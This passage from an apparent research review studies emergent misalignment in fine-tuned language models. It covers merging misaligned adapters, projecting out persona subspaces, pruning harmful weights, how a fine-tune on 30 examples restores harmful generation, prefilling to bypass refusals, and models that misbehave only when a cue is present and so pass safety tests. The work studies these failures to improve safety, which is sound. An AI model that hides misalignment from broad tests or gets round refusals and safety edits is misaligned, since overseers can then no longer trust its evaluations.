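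Larger models didn't merge better on a more varied set of tasks. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged eight specialist models for language-understanding tasks such as judging grammar and detecting paraphrases. With plain averaging, Qwen2.5 models lost 13.7% of the specialists' accuracy at 3 billion parameters, 17.4% at 7 billion and 19.0% at 14 billion. On one two-choice task, the largest model fell from 84.5% to 12.7%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had probably started reversing answers or giving invalid ones, not just forgotten the task. An average over many merges, like the one behind the scaling law, could hide such a failure.

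Results from merging published models are even less impressive. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) combined up to 12 public fine-tunes of each of four models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. Of the six merging methods they tested, only simple addition of task vectors reliably beat the original model, and its average gain was generally below 1%. They scored the models on 16 standard benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, so a merged model could do well on all 16 and still give dangerous advice, for example to a user who says they are bored.

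Across 28 pairs of specialists, Cao and colleagues also found no significant relationship between the accuracy lost in merging and either the cosine between task vectors or the share of weights with opposite signs. The similarity of the specialists' hidden states (their internal activations on the same inputs) was significantly related to the loss for four of the five merging methods. With only 28 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the cosine. The evidence for geometry is stronger in vision models, where *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) found that alignment between the models' gradients and main weight subspaces consistently went with better merges. But if similar activations make models easy to merge, clean merging is poor evidence of separate effects, because two models with the same misbehavior on every subject would also have very similar activations.

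### Measuring what survives a merge

Zhou and Rodolà used published model organisms, which were LoRA adapters trained on bad medical or risky financial advice. They had one of each for Qwen2.5-14B and for Llama-3.1-8B. To merge an adapter with a partner, they computed

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ) ΔW_adapter + λ ΔW_partner

At λ = 0 only the original adapter is present, and at λ = 0.5 the two adapters are mixed equally. Before mixing, the partner's update was rescaled to the same length as the original adapter's in each part of the network that the adapters change. Without this norm matching, a partner ten times as long would contribute slightly more than the original adapter at λ = 0.1, and the same λ would give different proportions for different partners.

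They measured two behaviors in each merged model. Broad misalignment was the rate of misaligned answers to eight general questions, and narrow misbehavior was the rate on eight matching questions from the training domain. The general question about being bored, for example, became one about being bored while waiting in a bank. The share of a behavior that survives is its retention:

retention = (score after merging − floor) / (score before merging − floor)

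The floor is the score of the model with no adapter, which is zero for both kinds of misalignment. A merge of two misaligned adapters is instead compared with the weighted average of the two parents' rates, so 100% retention means that the merged model's misalignment rate equals that average.

### Merging two misaligned adapters

When Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical and financial adapters, broad misalignment persisted at every mix they tested. It mostly disappeared when they merged one of these adapters with a harmless one instead. The table gives the percentage of misalignment retained.

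| λ | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89 | 78 | 92 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 91 | 62 | 86 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 51 | 86 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 83 | 37 | 88 | 19 |
| 0.4 | 96 | 10 | 83 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 0 | 91 | 0 |

The columns for harmless partners use the undiluted adapter as the baseline, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. The choice of baseline matters little at larger values of λ. If the baseline were a weighted average of the adapter's rate and zero, the 1% at an equal mix would become 2%. But at λ = 0.1, Qwen's 78% would become 87%, about the same as with a misaligned partner.

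Orthogonal updates can produce this pattern. In the earlier three-number illustration, the medical and financial updates had a cosine of zero, and each scored 3 on its own domain, 0 on the other's and 1 on a general question. An equal mix scores ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 on a medical question, half the original strength. On a general question it scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as either adapter alone. Equal merging thus weakens what is specific to each adapter and preserves what they share. The real medical and financial adapters probably share a misalignment direction, as several studies of similar adapters have found, so the result is roughly as expected.

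Clean merging is not evidence of containment, because a merged model can perform both training tasks even if both adapters also made it generally harmful. The merge would preserve that shared effect better than the behavior specific to either adapter.

Medical and financial advice are an easy case because the two datasets have the same conversational format. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an almost unrelated misalignment direction in one of the models Li and colleagues studied. Merging a code adapter with a medical one might therefore preserve much less of the broad misalignment.

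### Merging compared with joint training

Someone with several harmful datasets could train one adapter on each and merge them, or train a single adapter on all the data. Nadaf compared these options for insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice. The single adapter trained on about 230,000 tokens, split evenly among the four domains. The separate adapters each trained on one domain's quarter of the same data, and Nadaf merged them by adding their updates. The table shows how much, in nats, each adapter raised the log-probability of misaligned and aligned answers to questions outside the training domains. The margin is the rise for misaligned answers minus the rise for aligned answers.

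| Adapter | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained jointly on harmful data | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Sum of four separate harmful adapters | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Trained jointly on harmless data | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

Joint training raised the log-likelihood of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than merging did (95% interval 9.3 to 16.0). Nadaf had chosen this measure in advance and concluded that training on several harmful domains together has an effect beyond that of adding the weights. On the full margin, however, the difference reverses to −9.2 nats (−12.9 to −5.4), because joint training also made aligned answers much more likely, and merging did so to a lesser degree. Nadaf did not identify why fine-tuning on harmful data makes aligned answers more likely.

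Choosing the measure in advance protects against picking the favorable result afterward, but it doesn't make that measure the better guide to behavior. The margin seems more relevant to which answer a model will give, since it compares the two answers. Neither measure tracks behavior closely. The harmful and harmless joint adapters differ by only 6 nats on the margin, even though the harmful one gave far more misaligned answers. Nadaf had also decided in advance to treat an effect as meaningful only if it reached 40% of a single domain's own effect, which came to 47.3 nats once the runs were complete. The 12.6-nat effect was well below that threshold. The joint adapter's rate of answers judged misaligned was not reliably above the 15.4% average for single-domain adapters either. These results don't show that either method produces more broad misalignment.

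Zhou and Rodolà found a clearer advantage for joint training when the untrained ability was harmless. They used activation oracles, which are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025, *Activation Oracles*). One oracle was trained to classify activations, another to answer questions about system prompts, and a third to do both. None was trained to find a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. The jointly trained oracle found the word 23.7% of the time, while neither single-task oracle found it more than 9.5% of the time.

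Zhou and Rodolà merged the two single-task oracles using several methods and many weightings, but no merge came close to the joint oracle. The merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best one recovered 84% of the joint oracle's classification skill, after correction for guessing, but only 53% of its ability to find the secret word.

They then tried to reconstruct the joint update from the two single-task updates by choosing α and β to minimize

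‖ΔW_joint − αΔW_class − βΔW_question‖²

The best weighted sum of the parents' updates captured 37% of the joint update's squared length in Qwen3-8B and 30% in Gemma-2-9B. With only the rest of the joint update, the Qwen model identified no secret words. Gradually adding that part to the best weighted sum raised accuracy almost linearly from 9.7% to the full 23.7%. The joint oracle's ability therefore depends on a part of its update that no weighted sum of the parents' updates can supply.

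The parents' updates had a cosine of 0.08 in Qwen and 0.04 in Gemma, but cosines this low don't establish that the parents learned different things. *Mostly Reading* (2026) explains that each LoRA adapter starts with its own random matrix A, which limits early training to a few directions of the input. Even if two adapters received identical gradients, their different random matrices would give them a cosine of only about r/d, where r is the rank and d is the much larger input width. Across 11,175 pairs of adapters trained on different documents, the average cosine was 0.0066, nearly four times the value expected from identical gradients alone.

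The same point weakens the reconstruction result. A second joint oracle with a different random start might also lie mostly outside the parents' span, so the missing length alone is weak evidence of missing ability. The failed merges are better evidence. Oracles are also hard to evaluate because they can sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). Zhou and Rodolà reduced a related problem by excluding prompts on which the base model already revealed the word. Their experiment is good evidence that tests of two separate adapters can miss what joint training on the same data would produce, though it doesn't establish that this happens with misbehavior.

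### Diluting a misaligned adapter

When the partner is harmless, raising λ weakens both kinds of misbehavior, but the broad kind usually fades first. At λ = 0.4, the medical adapter for Qwen retained 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its narrow misbehavior. Zhou and Rodolà measured this gap for four adapters at seven values of λ. In 22 of the 28 cases, the adapter retained significantly less of its broad misalignment than of its narrow misbehavior, and the reverse was never true. In most of the other six, dilution had barely begun or both behaviors had almost disappeared.

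The order held up well when Zhou and Rodolà changed the setup. Two other partners for the Llama adapters, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieval, again gave significant gaps in 22 of 28 cases and no reversals. Changing the judge's cutoffs left between 19 and 22 significant cases in the main experiment, also with no reversals. A second judge agreed well with the first, as did one person who rated 62 answers. The financial adapters are weaker evidence because they had no ready-made in-domain questions, so Zhou and Rodolà had to write them. The Qwen financial adapter's misbehavior also fades later, and mixing in 25% of a random adapter left 87% of its broad misalignment and 88% of its narrow misbehavior.

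They deleted entries from each adapter's own update to test whether the order depends on a partner. The table gives the percentage of each behavior retained.

| Entries kept | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 25% | 74 | 86 | 57 | 80 |
| Random 75% | 48 | 67 | 36 | 59 |
| Random 50% | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Random 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a fuller test, with five proportions and three random draws for each of two adapters, narrow misbehavior was retained better than broad misbehavior in all 30 cases, and the difference was significant in 24. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that the update stores the narrow behavior more redundantly than the broad behavior, so that many different subsets of the update's entries can produce it.

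Redundancy may partly explain why broad misalignment weakens first, but a difference in strength could produce the same order. In the three-number illustration, the medical update scores 3 on medical questions and 1 on general ones. Suppose an answer is harmful when its score exceeds 0.7. Merging with a harmless partner at λ = 0.4 lowers the scores to 1.8 and 0.6, so only the medical answers remain harmful. Zhou and Rodolà's control fits this explanation, because shrinking an adapter without adding a partner also weakened broad misalignment first.

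Random deletion also shrinks the update. If the entries followed a bell curve, the largest quarter would hold about 72% of the update's squared length, while a random quarter would hold about 25%. Comparing large entries with random ones therefore partly compares a strong update with a weak one.

If broad misalignment disappears from a merged model because of lost strength, it may still be present in a weak form, as it was in the models that became broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the models' weights. Scaling up the weights of a diluted merge would be a straightforward way to check.

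### Merging rules and unmatched adapters

More elaborate merging rules removed more of both behaviors. DARE deletes random entries from each update and enlarges the rest to compensate. TIES deletes small entries and, where updates have opposite signs, keeps only the entries whose sign has the larger total magnitude. The table gives the percentage of each behavior retained at λ = 0.2 with a harmless partner.

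| Merging rule | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55 | 70 | 44 | 69 |
| DARE | 56 | 76 | 43 | 69 |
| Magnitude pruning | 40 | 70 | 37 | 61 |
| DARE-TIES | 39 | 59 | 33 | 49 |
| TIES | 26 | 50 | 14 | 36 |

DARE did about as well as linear merging even though it deletes entries at random. This is more evidence that strength matters, since DARE restores the lost size and the deletion experiment did not. TIES, which is supposed to reduce interference between tasks, was the most destructive method. A team that chose TIES to preserve every component's behavior would get a model that looks less misaligned on general questions but often still gives bad medical advice.

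People who merge adapters in practice don't usually match their norms, so Zhou and Rodolà also tried ordinary linear merging. With the mathematics adapter, broad misalignment again faded first, significantly so at all five values of λ tested. A 10% share of the retrieval adapter, however, removed both behaviors at once. Merging with a strongly aligned adapter can therefore eliminate the narrow harm too, at least as measured by these questions. All of these experiments merged LoRA adapters. Full fine-tunes might behave differently, because they can also change parts of the model that an adapter leaves alone.

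### When a merged model passes a broad test

Merging weakens untrained misbehavior faster than trained misbehavior, which creates a problem for safety testing. A team might merge a suspicious adapter with harmless ones, ask general questions, and take a low rate of misaligned answers as a sign that the adapter's harm is gone. If the Qwen medical adapter started from the rates that Soligo and colleagues measured in a similar model, about 60% on medical questions and 40% on general ones, the retention figures at λ = 0.4 would leave roughly 22% and 4%. At a rate of 4%, a test with 50 independent answers to general questions would miss the misalignment about 13% of the time, while more than one in five medical answers would still be bad.

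The risk is greatest at intermediate mixes. With little dilution, general questions still reveal the problem, and at an equal mix with a harmless partner of matched size, both the trained and untrained misbehavior are nearly gone. A tester who doesn't know what went into a merged model can't tell from general questions alone which case applies. Testing the adapters before merging doesn't solve this, because the same medical adapter keeps nearly all of its broad misalignment with one partner and almost none with another.

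## Removing broad misalignment by editing weights or activations

Diluting a misaligned adapter weakens its broad misbehavior first, but it also weakens the narrow misbehavior. A more precise edit might remove only the broad misbehavior. If so, developers could confine a fine-tune's effects to the narrow behavior, and there would be good reason to think that the model encodes the broad misbehavior separately.

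None of the edits Nadaf tried on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct greatly reduced broad misalignment while keeping the narrow behavior. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the same model and the same kinds of bad advice, but came much closer by setting a tiny fraction of the weights to zero before fine-tuning.

### Removing a persona from the activations

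Nadaf started from the persona core described earlier, a small set of directions that separate a "reckless" speaker from a "cautious" one in four domains. For each domain, Nadaf stacked the activation differences from many pairs of prompts and kept the four directions that captured most of them. Nadaf took the directions from the original model and fixed them before any harmful fine-tuning, so they can't be a by-product of the misbehavior they are supposed to explain.

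Removing several directions at once extends the ablation of a single one. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, then

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here Qᵀh gives the component of the activation h along each direction, and QQᵀh is the part of h to subtract. Nadaf applied this projection at layers 18, 24 and 30 throughout a fine-tune on bad advice, so training could no longer use the persona subspace at those layers.

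The projection reduced the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero across 83 groups of questions, and raised average coherence from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. However, the random subspace may have carried less of the model's ordinary activity, in which case removing it would disturb the model less, and Nadaf did not run a control matched for activity. The persona subspace also overlaps with a known direction for acting as an assistant (a mean cosine of 0.565), so the projection might have worked by disrupting assistant behavior in general. When the experiment was repeated with the overlap removed, the rate was still 0.0%, which addresses that concern fairly well.

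The projection also eliminated the narrow misbehavior, so it prevented misbehavior everywhere instead of containing it. Nadaf's adherence score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model learned the trained behavior, fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf had decided beforehand that a successful intervention could lower adherence by at most 5 points.

It is hard to tell what the projection removed. The adherence score comes from the same alignment ratings as the broad score, so anything that raises those ratings on every subject lowers adherence. Nadaf acknowledges that the projection may have removed the capacity to represent a bad character at all. Giving reckless medical advice may also be just one part of being reckless, in which case removing the persona would remove both. Even then, the narrow behavior could be separated from the broad one by other means, since Soligo and colleagues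 trained models that had only the narrow behavior.

The projection's effect depended heavily on when Nadaf applied it. When he applied it to an already fine-tuned model while it generated answers, misalignment fell by 36% (interval 17% to 52%), and a random subspace again had almost no effect. Either the fine-tuned model has other ways to produce misaligned answers, or the projection is a weaker operation at that stage, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

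### The same projection in the weight gradients

The natural counterpart in weight space is to stop the fine-tune from writing into the persona subspace. A layer writes to the residual stream through certain weight matrices, and training changes each of them using a gradient G. Nadaf filtered the gradient:

G′ = (I − QQᵀ)G

Multiplying by the identity matrix I leaves the gradient unchanged, so the formula subtracts only the part of the gradient that would write along the persona directions. The table compares this with projecting activations.

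| Intervention during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers (%) | Narrow adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Persona removed from activations | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| No intervention, activation experiment | 27.7 | 0.902 |
| Persona removed from gradients | 26.6 | 0.819 |
| No intervention, gradient experiment | 26.7 | 0.902 |
| Only the persona part of gradients kept | 11.5 | 0.507 |

Filtering the gradients had no effect on broad misalignment. The earlier example of a medical adapter that writes (1, 0, 0) suggests why. A later layer turns this into (1, 0, 2), where the third number controls harmfulness and stands for the persona subspace. The adapter never writes to that subspace, so the gradient filter leaves the update unchanged and the 2 still appears. Projecting the activations after the later layer would reset the 2 to zero.

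The two experiments differ both in where the projection acts and in how many kinds of weight matrix were trained (seven in the activation runs, two in the gradient runs), so each result is best compared with its own baseline. The last row of the table shows that an update that writes only along the persona directions can cause some misalignment, even though training doesn't need to write there.

### Pushing toward the persona and away from it

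Nadaf also added the persona subspace to the activations of the original model, which had not been fine-tuned. As the dose increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment at any dose. At the highest dose, the model with the added subspace was more misaligned than the fine-tuned model on seven of the eight standard questions.

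This is good evidence that the persona is enough to cause broad misalignment, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning causes misalignment in the same way. The subspace came from prompts that described the speaker as dangerously reckless, so adding it probably works much like giving the model that description. An injected vector is also the same for every prompt, whereas Li and colleagues found that the harm from fine-tuning is concentrated on prompts that resemble the training data.

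Subtracting a persona vector during fine-tuning can increase broad misalignment. When Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt did this with a 7-billion-parameter model, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%, whereas subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered the rate. When they instead projected the persona out during training at two other model sizes, broad misalignment fell in both.

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that the weights learn to compensate for the subtraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training loss is lowest when the persona's strength is 2. If the researchers subtract 1 throughout training, the weights must supply 3, and the persona's strength rises to 3 once the subtraction stops. Adding 1, as in preventive steering, has the reverse effect, since the weights need to supply only 1. A projection sets the strength to zero whatever the weights supply, so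 compensating doesn't lower the loss. The jump to 51% rests on one run per condition, so its exact size is unreliable, but the direction of the effect is a useful warning about subtracting during training.

Softer constraints leave more room for workarounds. Nadaf cites a 2026 study in which Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized features linked to misalignment during training, but the misalignment returned in a second pass through the data. Nadaf's projection remained effective through a second pass.

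### Three edits after training

Nadaf tried three ways of finding the direction behind a model's misalignment and removing it from the weights, and all of them failed. A working method would help someone who downloads an already misaligned model, since they can't change its training.

In the first test, Nadaf tried to separate a standing tendency to misbehave from the ability to depict a bad character on request, which a novelist might legitimately want. Nadaf extracted a direction for each, removed the ability direction from the tendency direction, and ablated what was left. If the tendency were separable, this should have reduced broad misalignment much more than the ability. It reduced the ability slightly more, though the difference was well within the noise. This was the least sensitive of the three tests, so it can't rule out some separation.

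For the second edit, Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of the three published adapters. This did not selectively reduce broad misalignment in any of them. The component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change, and removing it deleted no more than removing a random piece of the same size would have. The failure is unsurprising given how little of the update lay in those directions, and it is weak evidence about whether the misalignment could be edited out at all.

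The third edit changed the matrices that write to the residual stream. Nadaf replaced a writing matrix W with (I − QQᵀ)W, which can't write along the persona directions. To check whether the tendency was gone or only hidden, Nadaf injected the persona at increasing doses and recorded when the model began to favor misaligned answers. A model that had lost the tendency should need a larger dose and respond less steeply. The edited model began to favor misaligned answers at the same dose as the unedited one, 0.15, and its response was 1.21 times as steep. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared.

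The relapse at an unchanged dose is weaker evidence against the edit than it seems. Injection adds the persona directly to the residual stream, bypassing the edited matrices, and the layers that read it are still intact. Almost any edit confined to the writing matrices might fail this test. The re-formed subspace is stronger evidence against the edit, because it indicates that the edited model could still produce the old signal by itself.

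The test is also limited as evidence about behavior, because it measured the probabilities of prepared answers, and no judge rated free answers from the edited models. In a related experiment, injection made answers incoherent at a dose of about 0.1, before misalignment appeared. If the doses are comparable, a model at 0.15 may favor misaligned answers without being able to write a coherent one.

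Nadaf attributes all three failures to the choice of directions. Each edit applied directions found in the activations to the weights, without calculating how changing those weights would affect the output. In weight space, these directions overlapped with misalignment about as much as random ones would.

A better target may be Nadaf's "write core", eight directions built from the weight changes of the three published adapters. Fine-tuning concentrates its changes there about a hundred times more than expected by chance. When Nadaf prevented a fine-tune from using the write core, the preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for a random core of the same size. Judged misalignment fell only slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%. A large side effect was that the model's margin for writing in character as a bad author fell from 9.31 to 3.50. Nobody has yet tried editing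 the write core after training, so the evidence against post-hoc editing covers only the directions that Nadaf tried.

### Choosing individual weights

Orgad and colleagues edited single numbers in the weight matrices instead of directions. Their method is a form of pruning, which sets selected weights to zero. To choose them, the researchers took a prompt x with a harmful response and computed the loss L(x), which is high when the model gives that response a low probability. The score of weight Wᵢⱼ is

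I(Wᵢⱼ, x) = Wᵢⱼ · ∂L(x)/∂Wᵢⱼ

Setting the weight to zero changes it by −Wᵢⱼ, so the loss changes by about −I. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, and removing it raises the loss by about 0.1. This makes the harmful response less likely, so the weight had been helping to produce it. A weight with a positive score had been making the response less likely. Earlier versions of the method ignored the sign and would not have distinguished between these two kinds of weight.

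Orgad and colleagues averaged the scores over a few hundred examples and ranked the weights. They then made a second ranking on ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, to find weights that matter for harmless tasks. The pruned set is the difference between the two:

S(p, q) = S_harm(q) − S_useful(p)

S_harm(q) contains the top q percent of weights for harmful responses, and S_useful(p) contains the top p percent for useful ones. Weights in both sets stay in the model.

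Orgad and colleagues first targeted compliance with harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on writing malware. Pruning about 0.0005% of the weights, roughly 70,000 in a 14-billion-parameter model, greatly reduced harmful answers with little loss on standard benchmarks. Pruning random weights of similar size in the same matrices had essentially no effect. Pruning weights chosen for one kind of harm also reduced others. For example, pruning weights chosen using malware examples reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

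The procedure doesn't separate every ability this cleanly. When the researchers used it to remove factual knowledge, harmful generation declined roughly linearly with that knowledge.

### Pruning before a harmful fine-tune

For emergent misalignment, the procedure has an extra round of training:

1. Fine-tune the original model on 5,000 examples of bad advice in one domain.
2. Have the fine-tuned model answer another 1,000 prompts from that domain.
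3. Use those answers to score the weights of the original model, and prune it.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on bad advice and ask it general questions.

The first fine-tuned model is needed only to write the bad answers. The edit happens before the fine-tuning that would normally cause broad misalignment.

Orgad and colleagues tested pruning before fine-tuning on two Qwen models and a Llama model, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports datasets. Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment, while a matched random control didn't. In most cases, pruning with data from one domain worked about as well when the later fine-tuning data came from another. A developer could therefore prepare a model with one harmful dataset and get some protection against others.

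The most important result for containment is that the pruned models still learned the narrow behavior. A judge rated answers from 0 to 10 for how strongly they showed the trained misbehavior, such as bad medical advice. Models without fine-tuning scored at most 0.54. After fine-tuning, pruned and unpruned models both scored high and nearly the same, even on the prompts Orgad and colleagues had used to choose which weights to prune. So pruning didn't work by preventing the model from learning its task. Nadaf's projection failed to both reduce broad misalignment and preserve the narrow behavior.

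It does not show full containment, partly because the general test had only eight questions, each in two formats. The researchers also chose the p and q that gave the lowest rate of emergent misalignment within a limit on lost accuracy, which may make the results look better than they are when the pruning and fine-tuning domains match. Transfer between domains is less prone to this problem.

Orgad and colleagues counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if its content fell outside the training domain. A pruned model could therefore score well even if it brought bad medical advice into unrelated conversations, which would be a containment failure.

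Pruning the weights behind answers to harmful requests, such as "write malware", was a poor substitute. When the researchers then fine-tuned on bad advice, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. This control suggests at least two partly separate mechanisms, one for complying with harmful requests and another for giving harmful answers to innocent questions, although Orgad and colleagues describe harmfulness as a unified mechanism. Orgad also said in a talk recorded by the Bau Lab (2026) that the weights involved were not the same.

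### Alignment training and scale

Orgad and colleagues think alignment training makes harmful generation separable by compressing it into fewer weights. To compare models from different stages of training, they measured how much harmfulness could be removed from each while limiting the loss of accuracy on trivia questions.

In these comparisons, the researchers used two methods to get past refusals. The first was prefilling, in which they wrote the first words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. In a harder test, they also pruned the weights responsible for refusing. This test checks whether the pruning being evaluated removed the model's ability to produce harmful text or only made it refuse more often. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness achieved with a loss of at most 0.10 in trivia accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

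| Model | Prefilling (%) | Prefilling, refusal removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 57.2 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, pretrained | 97.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 90.4 | 39.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B, pretrained | 47.1 | not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference training | 98.0 | 94.1 |
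| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 95.6 |

The OLMo rows are the most useful because they follow one model through its training. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, most of the apparent separability depended on refusal. After the next stage, which trained the model to prefer some answers over others, harmful generation was separable even without refusal. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, resembled OLMo after supervised fine-tuning.

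The Qwen rows fit less well, because the pretrained model was as separable as the aligned one. Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data already included examples of alignment, and the pretrained model did use refusals or cautionary language in 48% of its answers before pruning. This explanation is plausible, but it means Qwen offers no clean comparison between an unaligned and an aligned model. Later OLMo stages had also been trained for longer, and Orgad said in the Bau Lab talk that it was very hard to separate the effect of longer training from that of alignment.

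Separability also increased with model size. In the Qwen family, the researchers couldn't separate harmful generation from useful abilities at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion they could, but the model lost significant accuracy. The two were most separable at 14 billion and 32 billion. This evidence concerns harmful requests. The weights behind emergent misalignment seem to be partly different, so the trend may not hold for them.

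If compression does explain emergent misalignment, it can make harmful abilities easier to separate in the weights but harmful behavior harder to contain. A compact mechanism that produces many kinds of harm is easy to distinguish from useful abilities, but a fine-tune that strengthens it for medical advice also strengthens it for other subjects. Orgad and colleagues make this point about larger models, whose harmful abilities are easier to prune and also more likely to change together.

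### Side effects that benchmarks missed

A pruned model can keep its benchmark scores and still behave differently on harmless prompts. Orgad and colleagues took models pruned for harmful requests and asked them for ordinary financial advice. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 2.3% of these questions before pruning and 70.1% afterward. After pruning, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct still answered nearly all of them at length, but it apologized first 73.0% of the time. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, and the effect of the edit seems to have spread from those to legitimate ones.

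Pruning almost entirely different sets of weights can affect the same behavior. Orgad and colleagues also identified the weights used to explain why a request is harmful and compared them with those used to produce harmful text. For every pair of abilities, the overlap was below 0.033 on a scale from 0 (no shared weights) to 1 (identical sets). Yet pruning the explanation weights in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct raised its harmfulness score under prefilling from 0.17 to 0.51. The researchers suggest indirect dependencies between the abilities. For example, the explanation weights may also contribute to refusal.

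### Recovery after pruning

The pruned models had lost much of their ability to write harmful text, but they still recognized harmful requests and could explain the danger. The underlying knowledge remained, and fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples partly restored harmful generation. A judge rated the answers from 1 to 10 for how useful they would be to a malicious person. The median was 9 for unpruned models, while many of the pruned models' answers scored between 1 and 4 because they resembled harmful answers but lacked practical detail.

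The attack used only thirty examples, and in the Bau Lab talk Orgad said that better training might restore more. The zeroed weights were free to change during fine-tuning. Orgad hadn't tried holding them at zero and doubted it would help, because in earlier work with a different method, fine-tuning had produced an alternative path.

Harmless fine-tuning can also undo some of the protection from pruning. After training on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions, the pruned Llama model's harmfulness score was 88% lower than the unpruned model's. The difference was 59% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 32% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The largest model kept the least protection, although its harmful generation was among the easiest to separate.

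Emergent misalignment may behave differently. When the pruned models were fine-tuned on thousands of examples of bad advice, they learned the narrow behavior fully, yet broad misalignment stayed lower. This suggests that pruning led training toward a narrower solution. That solution may not be stable, because the narrow models of Soligo and colleagues didn't stay narrow without a penalty, and pruned models have no such penalty. Orgad and colleagues tested recovery for harmful requests but not for emergent misalignment, so it is unknown whether their narrow models would stay narrow under longer training or with scaled-up weights.

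### Why the experiments disagree

The two teams most likely disagree because they chose what to edit in different ways. Both used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the base model can't explain the disagreement. A pruning score uses the gradient of the loss on harmful answers. That gradient depends on the Jacobian, which relates each weight to the model's outputs, so the score measures what changing a weight does on those particular inputs. Nadaf's post-hoc edits carried directions over from the activations without this step, relying instead on the direction of the weight change.

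Pruning and projection also change a matrix in different ways. In the Bau Lab talk, Orgad said that pruning usually removed 100 or fewer entries from a matrix that might be 4,000 by 4,000. Deleting 100 entries that are all in different rows and columns is a change of rank 100, although it affects only one entry in 160,000. Projecting out a four-dimensional subspace is a change of rank 4 at most, but it can alter nearly every entry. A search for a few important directions could therefore easily miss a small set of scattered weights, and vice versa.

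This may help explain a third result that seems to contradict the pruning work. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2026), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for a separate linear subspace for safety in Llama and Qwen models and didn't find one. Directions in weight space that strengthened safe behavior also strengthened useful behavior, and prompts with different safety implications activated overlapping representations. Both results could be true, because safety could be entangled with usefulness in every low-rank subspace even if some individual weights matter much more for harmful text than for anything else. Orgad and colleagues also explicitly excluded the most useful weights from pruning, which a projection onto a subspace doesn't do.

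The few weights behind harmful generation are also spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues searched for a short run of layers where pruning would work as well as pruning the whole model. Five to seven consecutive layers were enough for refusal, but harmful generation required half of the layers in Llama, and no run of up to half the layers was enough in the Qwen models. A mechanism can involve few weights and still be spread through most of the network, so editing a few layers may leave much of it working.

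The effect of timing is harder to assess because the studies also differ in other ways. Orgad and colleagues pruned before the harmful fine-tuning, while Nadaf's three failed edits came after it. Nadaf's gradient filter acted during training and also failed, so intervening before training ends isn't sufficient. Using Orgad and colleagues' scores to prune an already misaligned model would show whether it is necessary.

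Nobody has established whether the two methods affect the same mechanism. Orgad said in the Bau Lab talk that the team hadn't tested whether the pruned weights belong to the circuits that other researchers had found in activations. One direct check would be to extract the persona subspace from a pruned model and inject it at increasing doses. If the pruned model became broadly misaligned at the usual dose, that would mean pruning had left the persona in place and only kept the fine-tune from using it.

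## Misbehavior that appears only when a cue is present

A fine-tuned model that answers general questions harmlessly may still misbehave broadly, but only when a prompt contains cues resembling its training data. This is called conditional misalignment. It is a form of suppression rather than containment, and a model with it will pass any test that leaves out the cue.

Dubiński and colleagues ran the main test of this in April 2026. They tried three ways of reducing emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterward, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behavior seems acceptable. They confirmed that each can reduce misalignment on the usual eight questions, then added cues from the training data to the test prompts.

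### Poisonous fish recipes

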